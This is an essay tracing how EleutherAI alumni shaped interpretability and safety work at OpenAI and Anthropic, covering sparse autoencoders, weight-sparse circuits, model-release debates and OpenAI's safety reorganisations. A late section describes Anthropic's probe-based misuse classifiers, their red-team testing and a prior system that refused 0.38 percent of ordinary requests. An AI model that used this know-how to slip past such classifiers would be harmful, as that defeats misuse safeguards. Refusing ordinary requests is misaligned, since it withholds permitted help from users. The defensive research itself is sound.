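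The bracket circuit holds up best against this criticism, because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model. Gao's rule about baselines also applies to his own work here. The dense model was a strong baseline for circuit size, but the obvious baseline for the pruning itself is a nonsense task, and Drori ran that test rather than Gao.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied weights individually, without pruning, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To check a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance, while restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply could recover at most 25 percent. A weight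 counted as interpretable only if its rule also worked on new text.

By this test, 15 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao's sparse model and 9.6 percent in Drori's were interpretable, compared with 1.5 percent in Drori's dense model and 0.4 percent in EleutherAI's Pythia-70M. Sparse training therefore seems to make a model easier to read, whatever the faults of pruning. But most of the surviving weights had no reliable rule for when they matter, and such a rule does not explain what a weight contributes.

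Others have tried to achieve sparsity with fewer resources. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix of an existing dense model as the product of two sparse ones. Their method needs no second model and less than 1 percent of the data that rival methods use. At equal accuracy, their circuits usually had fewer connections. They replaced a single matrix in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but replaced all the attention and neuron matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small, after some extra training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) gives reason for caution about such methods, because pruning an image model made its weights more modular but not its computation.

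### Where the taste came from

Gao's liking for scaling laws is the easiest part of his taste to trace. It leads back to OpenAI, whose scaling laws helped inspire EleutherAI's founders. Gao would have met the idea at both organizations, and he continued the habit with his formula for the error of SAEs.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also built their experiment almost entirely from OpenAI's materials. The language models came from the GPT-3 series, and the gold model came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier work on training models to follow instructions. Schulman had led the paper that introduced their reinforcement-learning algorithm, and he and Hilton had worked on the project that supplied their method for estimating best-of-$n$ scores. The design can be explained without reference to EleutherAI, but the choice of subject might not be, because Gao had written about alignment in the GPT-NeoX-20B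 paper and, according to EleutherAI, went to OpenAI to continue an agenda he already had.

The insistence on fair comparisons is more likely to predate the lab. Gao's work on the Pile and the Evaluation Harness already depended on testing models on equal terms, though he may have brought the habit to EleutherAI rather than learned it there.

The EleutherAI connection is weakest for fully explained circuits. The idea of circuits came from research on image models, and none of Gao's credited work at EleutherAI was on interpretability. By the time the weight-sparse paper appeared, he had spent more than three years at OpenAI and had seen firsthand the limits of SAEs on GPT-4.

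## Open release inside closed labs

When OpenAI published Gao's work on weight-sparse models, it released the weights for anyone to download, as EleutherAI had done with its own models. It has not released the weights of GPT-4 or of the SAE that Gao's team trained on GPT-4.

### Four kinds of openness

Working in public means planning, debugging and arguing where strangers can watch. A published paper gives the results, usually after the work is over. Released code lets other people run the same procedure on their own models, and released weights let them run, examine and alter the original model. Groups often do some of these things without the others. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 but withheld the weights, while BigScience released a large model that its members had discussed in a private chat.

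Phang and colleagues distinguished EleutherAI's open collaboration from its "open-access end products", and thought almost no other research lab collaborated so openly. While training GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI left the live log of the run public without telling anyone, to see who would notice. An anonymous user of the forum 4chan found it first, but the other users ignored the discovery. 4chan users found the log again more than a week later, in November 2021, and people started asking about the model.

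Publishing models can have more effect than offering them on request. EleutherAI promised the partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but about a year later it had received no serious requests. When it released the Pythia models in December 2022, two papers cited them within a week and a dozen people wrote to the group. The Pythia models were also smaller and better suited to research, so easier access may explain only part of the difference.

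### What EleutherAI would not release

EleutherAI's work was public by default, but the group did not believe everything should be released. Leahy has said that, while he led it, the group favoured releasing particular things for particular reasons, such as language models of the size it was training. He says it would not have released a model that advanced the frontier, and that it delayed or withheld some discoveries because they could do harm. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because a group that withholds a dangerous idea has good reason not to describe it.

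EleutherAI published its reasons for releasing models in *Why release a large language model*. The first was safety research, some of which requires access to a model's internals. Some abilities worth studying also appear only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous" and wanted researchers to study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

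The same reasoning limited what the group would release. It wrote that it would keep a model with one quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, private because nobody could know what such a model might be capable of. It did not say at what size between the two it would stop releasing models, so the policy gave little guidance on a model ten or a hundred times larger than GPT-3.

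EleutherAI next argued that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper. Readers learned that a simple method kept working as developers spent more on it, and any well-funded organisation could then copy it. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1 percent of actors to cause more than 99 percent of the harm, and thought that withholding weights would not stop them. These percentages are guesses. If they are roughly right, a lab that publishes a striking result but withholds the model has already released the more dangerous part.

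EleutherAI also doubted that delay would protect anyone from machine-written propaganda. It compared language models to Photoshop, which society had learned to live with by studying faked images. It suspected that restricting a model to a paid online service cost a company little and let it claim a contribution to safety. Leahy said in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* that convincing machine-written text would become cheap whatever EleutherAI did. He therefore thought EleutherAI's main influence was to give academics and others with few resources a model to study, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

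Leahy later made non-disclosure the default at Conjecture. EleutherAI still argues for access, though in 2026 it emphasizes that decisions about powerful AI should not belong only to the employees of a few companies. It also thinks independent researchers must be able to study the models.

### The worry about speeding up other developers

Nora Belrose defends openness against the concern that published code, data and weights help other developers build dangerous systems sooner and leave less time to make them safe.

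*Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code beforehand, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner, with a 90 percent confidence interval of one to six months. Meta would have finished OPT-175B, its own copy of GPT-3, about two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). Meta would have saved less time because its staff was larger and more experienced. Lacking a big enough dataset and the code to process one delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks.

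EleutherAI took about 19 months from its founding to release GPT-NeoX-20B, so two months is roughly a tenth of that time. On these estimates, OpenAI's secrecy hardly delayed a rich company, which supports EleutherAI's claim that secrecy cannot stop well-funded actors. But it delayed the volunteers about four times as long. The disagreement therefore depends partly on who is dangerous. Someone who mainly fears large companies or governments has less reason to keep code private than someone who fears small groups. Published weights help small groups most, because these groups can skip the training.

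A release can also be more useful than its developer intended. In July 2021 OpenAI released image generators trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI was willing to release them only because they could not produce anything outside ImageNet's categories. Within six days, an EleutherAI member had combined them with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. The new program steered the generator towards pictures that CLIP scored highly, which let it draw from written descriptions.

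EleutherAI was proud of this, since artists could now run a text-to-image program without spending millions of dollars on training. It is also good evidence against open release. OpenAI had judged the risks of the generators in the form it released them, and within a week someone had combined them with another model and removed the limit OpenAI was relying on. The consequences were mild in this case, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

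### What the alumni's labs released

Gao's work at OpenAI and Cunningham's at Anthropic show what happened to the preference for open release inside companies that sell access to their models. Besides the papers on over-optimisation, SAEs and weight-sparse models, Gao co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 described what individual neurons in GPT-2 respond to.

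| Project | Paper | Code | Weights | Data | Not released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, over-optimisation, 2022 | Public | None announced in the main text | None announced in the main text | None announced in the main text | The GPT-3-series models behind the experiments |
| OpenAI, neuron explanations, 2023 | Public | For explaining and scoring neurons | None announced, though the team trained some new models | Explanations and scores for 307,200 neurons, with a viewer | GPT-4, which wrote the explanations |
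| Gao and colleagues, SAEs, 2024 | Public | Yes | SAEs for GPT-2 Small | Viewer for the latents of GPT-2 Small and GPT-4 | GPT-4 and the weights of its SAE |
| Templeton and colleagues, SAEs, 2024 | Public | None known | None known | Example features in the paper | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse models, 2025 | Public | For running the models and drawing circuits | All the sparse models, with their pruned circuits | None listed | Training code and Python training text are not on the release list |

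OpenAI seems to have decided which models to release by whether they came from its commercial line. It opened small research models and kept its frontier models closed, but size does not explain the 2022 row. The smallest reward models in that project had 3 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as the smallest Pythia model, and could hardly have been dangerous. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had built them on the GPT-3 series, which OpenAI was selling.

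Outsiders could still use the paper to test the result, with help from EleutherAI's models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a reproduction that used models derived from Pythia to write the answers and to serve as proxy reward models. A public reward model from AlpacaFarm replaced OpenAI's gold model. The gold scores rose and then fell, much as OpenAI's had. To see the effect clearly with best-of-$n$ sampling, the researchers had to add 25 percent noise to the preference labels, because they could not optimise as hard as OpenAI had. They could confirm the general shape of the curves, but not OpenAI's exact measurements on GPT-3.

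OpenAI released far more from the 2023 project. The 307,200 neurons are those of the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers of 6,400. OpenAI withheld that model in 2019 but published it later that year, so the model was already public. The explaining and scoring code ran on models that outsiders could use through OpenAI's paid API. However, one user who tried to work out how the team had recorded its neurons complained that the demonstration notebooks did not run.

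OpenAI released only the viewer for the GPT-4 SAE. Visitors can look up a latent and read passages that activate it, but they cannot feed the SAE new text or change a latent's strength to see how GPT-4 responds. Gao and colleagues did not say why OpenAI withheld the weights. One plausible reason is that the decoder's shape would reveal GPT-4's unpublished width. Another is that outsiders could do very little with the SAE without GPT-4's activations as input.

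The project's method was the part other researchers could reuse. In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI hoped that Gao and colleagues' paper would make it easier for researchers to train SAEs at scale. One of the paper's researchers said in an online discussion that they wanted to give others a working recipe, so that the field would run into the limits of SAEs sooner and waste less time wondering whether an SAE had been badly trained.

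Anthropic published its SAE paper online in May 2024, and in May 2026 Templeton and colleagues posted a copy to a public archive under a licence that allows anyone to reuse and adapt it with credit. But outsiders cannot repeat the experiments because they don't have access to the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, so they have to rely on the features and tests that Anthropic chose to show.

The 2025 release is the most complete. Gao and colleagues published the weights "to make it easier to replicate our results". OpenAI also converted the model behind the bracket-counting circuit into a version that a short script can download and run (*Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*). Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later included one of Gao's sparse models in their test of individual weights, which outsiders could not have done if OpenAI had kept the model private.

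OpenAI's release was partial by EleutherAI's standard, though. Pythia let researchers study how a circuit formed or train the model again, while OpenAI's files let them examine only the finished models and circuits. OpenAI probably gave up little by releasing them. Its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the models as much smaller than frontier models, and they are so inefficient that a competitor would gain nothing by deploying them.

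None of the five teams worked in public the way EleutherAI did, but the acknowledgements show private conversations between people at different companies. The 2022 paper thanks two of Gao's co-authors on GPT-NeoX-20B, and the 2024 SAE paper thanks Cunningham, whose team at Anthropic was working on the same problem. These conversations may have improved the research, but outsiders could not read them or join in.

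### Tools that came back to EleutherAI

EleutherAI built public tools from the results of two of Gao's projects. One is Sparsify, a library that EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes as roughly following the recipe in OpenAI's SAE paper. Sparsify uses TopK. EleutherAI considers TopK better in every respect that matters than the L1 penalty that Cunningham and colleagues used in their Pythia experiments, and does not plan to support L1. The library also uses a rule OpenAI found for setting the learning rate, which makes it inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents.

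EleutherAI created the repository for its *sparsify* library on 24 May 2024, according to the software's index entry (*sparsify*, 2024). This was three days after Anthropic published its SAE paper and 13 days before OpenAI announced its own. OpenAI's recipe probably shaped the library but did not prompt it.

The engineering had to suit a group with less money. Many SAE libraries first save a model's activations to disk. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 activations per token in each, so saving the activations for a billion tokens from every layer in a 16-bit format would take about 260 TB. Sparsify computes activations as it needs them instead of saving them, but anyone who wants to try different settings has to compute them all again.

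OpenAI split the latents of one very large SAE into 512 pieces, while EleutherAI's Sparsify can put the SAEs for different layers on different processors. This suits a researcher who wants many SAEs of moderate size. EleutherAI's example trains an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on eight processors, using at most 48 GB of memory on each. The group has also published trained SAEs for the same model, with 32 latents for every activation, or about 131,000 per layer.

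The other tool writes descriptions of latents, building on the method of the 2023 neuron project. OpenAI had acknowledged that its version took a lot of computing power and that it explained only which text activated a neuron, not how the neuron then affected the model's output.

EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces five methods for scoring descriptions of a model's features, all of which need less compute than earlier methods. One of them, intervention scoring, changes a feature's activation and checks whether the effect on the model can be interpreted. It explains some features that the earlier methods did not.

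EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. Llama's descriptions were somewhat worse than Claude's. At the same rates, describing all 16.8 million latents of OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE would cost about $15,000 with Llama, compared with $2.2 million before, but only OpenAI has the GPT-4 weights needed to do this in full.

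Neither tool depended on an alumnus bringing methods back to EleutherAI, because OpenAI had published both methods. Gao stayed active on EleutherAI's server and may have answered questions there. TopK came from a 2013 paper on image data, which Gao and colleagues cite.

### Releases without alumni

If alumni made labs more open, projects without them should have released less. Alumni contributed to two tools that might otherwise serve as comparisons. OpenAI released Transformer Debugger in 2024 to help researchers work out why a small language model gives a particular answer. The reference list of Gao and colleagues names Gao as a co-author of Transformer Debugger. Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits in 2025 and then released tools for using it on open-weight models. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists Cunningham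 as a co-author of the method paper. Goodfire rebuilt the method on GPT-2 Small and tested whether it could recover a mechanism that researchers already understood.

OpenAI's earlier releases are a cleaner comparison. In February 2019, more than a year before EleutherAI existed, it published a paper on GPT-2, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) quotes OpenAI's reason, the risk of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and its admission that it was unsure of the decision. The image generators of 2021 also came out before Gao or Ben Wang joined. OpenAI was therefore already publishing papers, releasing models it considered limited and holding back stronger ones, and it did much the same with Gao's projects.

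It is harder to tell whether EleutherAI alumni influenced OpenAI's decision to release the weights of its gpt-oss language models in 2025. The company employed at least one alumnus by then, but there is no public account of who argued for the release.

Google DeepMind is the best comparison from the same period because nobody on the roster went there. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Outsiders could download both the SAEs and the models, which they could not do with GPT-4 or Claude. DeepMind's researchers could offer this without any EleutherAI alumni because the company had already released Gemma 2. Gao's team did the same for GPT-2 Small, which was also public. In 2025 OpenAI published every sparse model, not just a sample. Gao may have pushed for this fuller release, but the company has not said whose decision it was.

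## What happened to the teams

OpenAI dissolved the team behind its GPT-4 sparse autoencoder about three weeks before it announced the results. Leo Gao, the project's main contributor, kept his job, and the company kept working on interpretability. Anthropic kept its interpretability team, but Hoagy Cunningham's recent papers are about blocking misuse.

### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI's alignment team was called Reflection at the end of 2020 and was later renamed Alignment. In July 2023, its members joined Superalignment.

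William Saunders, a colleague of Gao's but not an EleutherAI alumnus, worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. By his own account, he turned a colleague's idea into a method for using one language model to describe another model's features. He then managed four people whose study of features in context led to Transformer Debugger. He resigned in February 2024, three months before the team closed. He listed dates and projects but gave no reason for leaving, so his account is good evidence of who worked on what but doesn't show how OpenAI treated the team.

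The main complaint about that treatment concerns OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power over four years. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never learned how the company would calculate this. One source said it could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. In the last case, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year and still claimed to be on schedule.

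Kahn's anonymous sources said that the team got a much smaller share through the company's quarterly budget, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra processors between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to their claims.

Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its computing power. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

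Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was closing the team and would reassign them. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and described an approach to safety with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones.

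Gao's project survived this. When the SAE paper came out in June, Gao and colleagues still described it as the work of the "Superalignment Interpretability team". They thanked Leike and Sutskever for creating the research environment that made it possible, and David Farhi for supporting the work after the two had left. Acknowledgements rarely record disputes, so these are weak evidence of what happened inside the company. But the team trained an SAE on GPT-4, so the shortage of computing power did not stop this project, though it may have affected others.

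### Interpretability under new managers

Dan Mossing leads OpenAI's interpretability team, according to his undated MATS profile. He worked with Gao on the 2023 paper about explaining neurons and commented on a draft of the SAE paper, so the leadership stayed with people who knew the earlier work.

The research changed direction. In 2025 OpenAI published both the study that used SAEs to investigate emergent misalignment and Gao's work on weight-sparse models. Mossing says in his profile that he is most interested in simple, practical methods for making models safer. By late 2025 Gao was arguing for the much more ambitious goal of understanding networks fully. Their team evidently accommodated both aims, which may be why Gao said that his views were not necessarily the team's.

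### OpenAI's later reorganisations

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since Superalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* covers most of the changes up to July 2026.

| Date | Change | Effect on the alumni |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment | Gao's team closed, but he stayed |
| October 2024 | The AGI Readiness team ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned | None known |
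| February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment | None known |
| July 2026 | OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research leader | Unclear |
| Late July 2026 | OpenAI divided the Preparedness team's work among senior staff | None known |

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web and Gizmodo describe the team as Superalignment's successor, but the two resemble each other mostly in name. OpenAI later moved Mission Alignment's seven employees to other teams.

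The closing of Mission Alignment did not end alignment research at OpenAI, because the company also had a separate Alignment team that did technical research. In *Announcing*, a December 2025 post about the company's new alignment blog, a member of that team wrote that they had found more safety research than they expected when they joined in January. There is no sign that the closing affected Gao.

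The July merger is harder to judge. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and his teams began reporting to Glaese, the head of alignment. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff the change would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product. Gizmodo mocked the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders but found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

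The critics' objection matters most for people who approve launches. Interpretability researchers depend more on computing power and access to models, and a research leader might be well placed to provide both. It is also unclear where the interpretability team sits in the new structure. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation. That description could cover Gao's work.

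OpenAI disputes the last change in the table. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded Preparedness, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. A spokesperson denied this and said the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject, and mainly disagree about whether they still form a team.

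### From features to safeguards at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities, as Lindsey described, but it has not closed.

Cunningham's published work has moved further. The reference list of *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) names Cunningham as first author of a 2025 Anthropic post on making misuse classifiers cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into a full system. It states that all its authors work at Anthropic, which confirms a job that Cunningham's earlier paper there only implied. Cunningham's co-authors include Leike, who formerly co-led Gao's team at OpenAI. The author list does not show whether Cunningham also changed teams.

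A constitutional classifier is a model trained to recognise exchanges that break a written set of rules, the constitution, which here covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the answer. The system added 23 percent to the computing needed and refused 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. It also missed some answers that looked harmless when read without the question.

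The new design has a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. People Anthropic asked to attack the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system over 695,000 queries, and two in the new one over 226,000. At the old rate they would have found about four in the new one, so luck could explain some of the improvement. The new classifier cost about 50 percent more to run.

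To save money, the team added a cheaper classifier that reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. The cheap classifier costs about a third as much per exchange and passes on about 10 percent of the traffic. If the expensive one costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units. The cheap classifier accounts for 77 percent of that, so any further large saving had to come from it.

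Reading Claude's activations makes that check almost free, because Claude has to compute them anyway to write its answer. The team used a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. With 4,096 activations, for example, the probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token. A separate classifier with a billion parameters would need roughly a billion.

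Training the probe was awkward because each label describes a whole exchange, while the system has to classify an answer as Claude writes it. A harmful answer may begin harmlessly. The researchers therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens most relevant to the classification, so that the probe could treat such a beginning as harmless.

They also averaged the totals over a run of consecutive tokens and then converted the average into a probability. If one token in a window of 16 scores 8 and the other 15 each score −2, the first token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9 percent. The average score is −1.4, which gives about 20 percent, so one unusual token is not enough to classify the answer as harmful.

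The final system uses a probe for the first check and combines a probe with a separate classifier for the second. The combination worked better than either alone, perhaps because the separate classifier takes only the text as input, while the probe uses Claude's representation of it. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that read whole exchanges, and it flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges in real traffic.

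In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is strong evidence against the general-purpose jailbreak the testers were looking for, but weaker evidence against one that works on a single question. Experts outside the bounty programme had broken the version without probes, though it took them substantial effort and automated tools.

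The probes require much less understanding of the model than SAEs were supposed to provide. Researchers supply labelled examples of one kind of harm, and nobody has to know what the individual weights mean. Linear probes had also outperformed SAE latents in Google DeepMind's experiment on detecting harmful intent. In later work, Cunningham still reads activations but no longer tries to list a model's concepts without labels.

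### What the alumni have said in public

Gao publicly criticised OpenAI in early 2026 over a military contract, not its safety research. The company had agreed to let the US military use its models in classified networks for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said the contract also cited existing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the company would build systems to refuse forbidden requests. Gao called the apparent extra restrictions "window dressing" on X (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Charles Bullock, a legal researcher, partly agreed. He noted that the military can change its own policies on autonomous weapons, but thought the contract did seem to bind it to current interpretations of surveillance law.

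In March 2026, Kahn described Gao as an OpenAI employee working on alignment. Gao had commented on a forum some months earlier as a member of the interpretability team, and he had criticised OpenAI under his own name while working there.

In their research on Anthropic's safeguards, Cunningham and colleagues reported that the cost and refusal rate of the previous system had limited its use, and that no defence is perfectly robust. They were working to improve the safeguards, and their criticisms don't show what Cunningham thinks of Anthropic's wider decisions.

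The harshest public criticism of OpenAI's safety work has come from people outside the roster. Daniel Kokotajlo said he left the company because he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". After more safety researchers left, a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about the risks crucial.

Until 2024, OpenAI's separation agreements allowed it to take back a former employee's vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing it.

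Current staff may also have reasons for caution. In October 2026 three safety and alignment researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company fired them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that employees had been able to disagree openly and consult outside experts, but that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to do either. This is one side of a dispute, and none of the three is on the roster. If they are right, an alumnus who stays quiet about OpenAI's safety work may be worried about their job, so their silence is poor evidence of approval.

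## Did EleutherAI shape the labs' work?

Leo Gao and Hoagy Cunningham both worked on EleutherAI projects and then did safety research at a lab. Anyone who concludes from this that EleutherAI shaped the labs' research has to defend three premises:

1. The alumni acquired a skill or a taste at EleutherAI.
2. They used it in the lab.
3. The lab's work would otherwise have been different.

If each of the three premises has a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only about 34 percent. There are also rival explanations. The people who joined EleutherAI may have been able enough to reach the labs anyway, or they may have learned from the lab's own culture. Other researchers may also have been finding the same things at the same time, so that the lab would have made the same progress without them.

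### What the alumni learned and what they brought

Selection effects are hard to rule out because anyone could join EleutherAI and choose their own projects, and people tend to volunteer for what they can already do. Wes Brown had experience in high-performance computing and networking before helping with the InfiniBand network for GPT-NeoX-20B. In EleutherAI's retrospective, Brown credited the group with a career shift into machine-learning infrastructure. By that account, the group helped Brown apply existing skills to a new field.

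Hailey Schoelkopf's comment is better evidence of a shared taste in research. Schoelkopf wrote that people at EleutherAI were united by "an understanding of what defines good, lasting research", and reported learning a great deal there. But people who already had that understanding may also have sought each other out. Biderman met Schoelkopf through BigScience, another open project. EleutherAI also chose which comments to publish, so comments from unhappy volunteers are probably missing.

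It is easier to show that the alumni used their earlier experience. Cunningham worked on SAEs as a volunteer and again at Anthropic, and Gao wrote large-scale training code at OpenAI. However, Gao's colleagues supplied some of the main ideas in the GPT-4 project. According to Gao and colleagues, Gabriel Goh suggested TopK, and Alec Radford suggested adding a floor to the formula for reconstruction error. Among the work that had shown the promise of SAEs, they also cite a 2016 article by Goh, written four years before EleutherAI existed. They compared TopK with an L1 design from Anthropic, not from Cunningham's volunteer paper.

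### How sparse autoencoders reached language models

The strongest reason to doubt EleutherAI's influence is that the labs might have developed the same methods independently. This matters for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the only method that an alumnus is known to have worked on at EleutherAI and then at a lab.

The mathematics is much older than language models. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed how to learn a large dictionary of patterns such that any image is a combination of a few of them. Olshausen later helped to apply the idea to BERT, a language model with 12 layers. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, assumed that a list of activations $x$ has the form

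$$x = \Phi\alpha + \epsilon$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the dictionary's patterns, $\alpha$ holds their strengths, most of which are zero, and $\epsilon$ is noise. An SAE's decoder computes the same sum, but Yun and colleagues used an iterative algorithm instead of an encoder to find the strengths for each input.

One of their patterns came to represent "left" in the sense of departing, though at the bottom of the network it also responded to phrases such as "left hand". By the fourth layer, a classifier that used only this pattern's strength identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5 out of 100. The F1 score penalises both misses and false alarms. A copy of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3. The four researchers worked at Facebook, Berkeley and New York University, and none listed an EleutherAI affiliation.

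In 2022, Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" recommended dictionary learning as one way to separate overlapping features. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge followed this suggestion at Conjecture and published an interim report the same year, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, then trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and checked whether it found those directions.

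For each planted direction, they found the most similar direction in the SAE, then averaged the similarities. The SAE recovered nearly all the planted directions, which slightly surprised them. It did so over almost a tenfold range of penalties, and even with a dictionary several times larger than necessary. Results on a small real language model looked different, and they could not yet explain why. They published the work unfinished so that others could build on it sooner.

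Cunningham and a collaborator repeated the toy experiment and released their code, because Conjecture's was proprietary. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who had commented on Conjecture's interim report, also repeated the experiment. In June 2023 Cunningham opened a thread about the project on EleutherAI's server, and the work moved there. Sharkey, by then at the safety organisation Apollo Research, co-wrote the resulting paper, which appeared in September. In it, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the interim report had motivated their work.

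Anthropic published "Towards Monosemanticity" on 4 October 2023, only weeks later, and called the volunteers' project a "parallel investigation". Its own team had been exploring several ways to deal with superposition since 2022, and Bricken was the first there to implement SAEs and argue for them. Anthropic also credited Sharkey's team with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still treating them as one option among several. Conjecture's work may have influenced Bricken's recommendation, since he knew it well.

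The two papers differ enough that neither looks like a copy of the other. Anthropic trained its SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model, while the volunteers used at most 50 million from larger Pythia models. Anthropic also reset dead latents during training and got good results on neuron activations, where the volunteers had struggled. Anthropic cited the volunteers' paper as an encouraging sign that the method could work on larger models, but it already had preliminary results of its own that pointed the same way.

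Without the volunteers, the method would probably have become public a few weeks later. Anthropic already had the method when it hired Cunningham, who brought useful experience.

EleutherAI more plausibly influenced the labs indirectly. Two of its founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, helped start the company where Sharkey's team worked. Black commented on the interim report, as did Noa Nabeshima, a co-author of the Pile. Sharkey and his co-authors trained their language model on the Pile's Wikipedia text. Anthropic also trained its one-layer model on the Pile, because it wanted a standard dataset from outside the company. Anthropic's interpretability team was therefore using EleutherAI's data before Cunningham joined, although another public dataset might have served as well.

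### Ideas that crossed between labs

The acknowledgements in these papers show how much the groups were talking to each other.

| Work | Where the researchers worked | People they thanked from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | Conjecture | Bricken of Anthropic |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | EleutherAI, MATS, Apollo Research and others | Gao and five members of another OpenAI team; Adam Jermyn of Anthropic |
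| Anthropic, October 2023 | Anthropic | Cunningham and three co-authors; Steven Bills, William Saunders and Daniel Mossing of OpenAI; Olshausen |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | OpenAI | Bricken, Chris Olah and Adly Templeton of Anthropic; Cunningham; Sharkey |

Bricken and Cunningham appear on both sides of the table, but the exchange of ideas didn't require anyone to change employers. In October 2023 Anthropic thanked Cunningham separately from its own staff, so the exchange began before Cunningham worked there. OpenAI's researchers discussed experiment design with the volunteers, and OpenAI gave them credits to use its models.

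Acknowledgements do not record what people said, so they cannot show which conversations mattered. EleutherAI may have made some of those conversations easier. Gao was still active on its server when he commented on Cunningham's paper. But the five other OpenAI researchers who helped have no known connection to EleutherAI.

### Who gets credit for the volunteers' paper?

EleutherAI lists the paper by Cunningham and colleagues among its publications. When one of the group's leaders described it as EleutherAI work in an online discussion, another participant objected. They said they thought people at Apollo had done most of the work and EleutherAI had only provided computing power, much as OpenAI had provided model credits.

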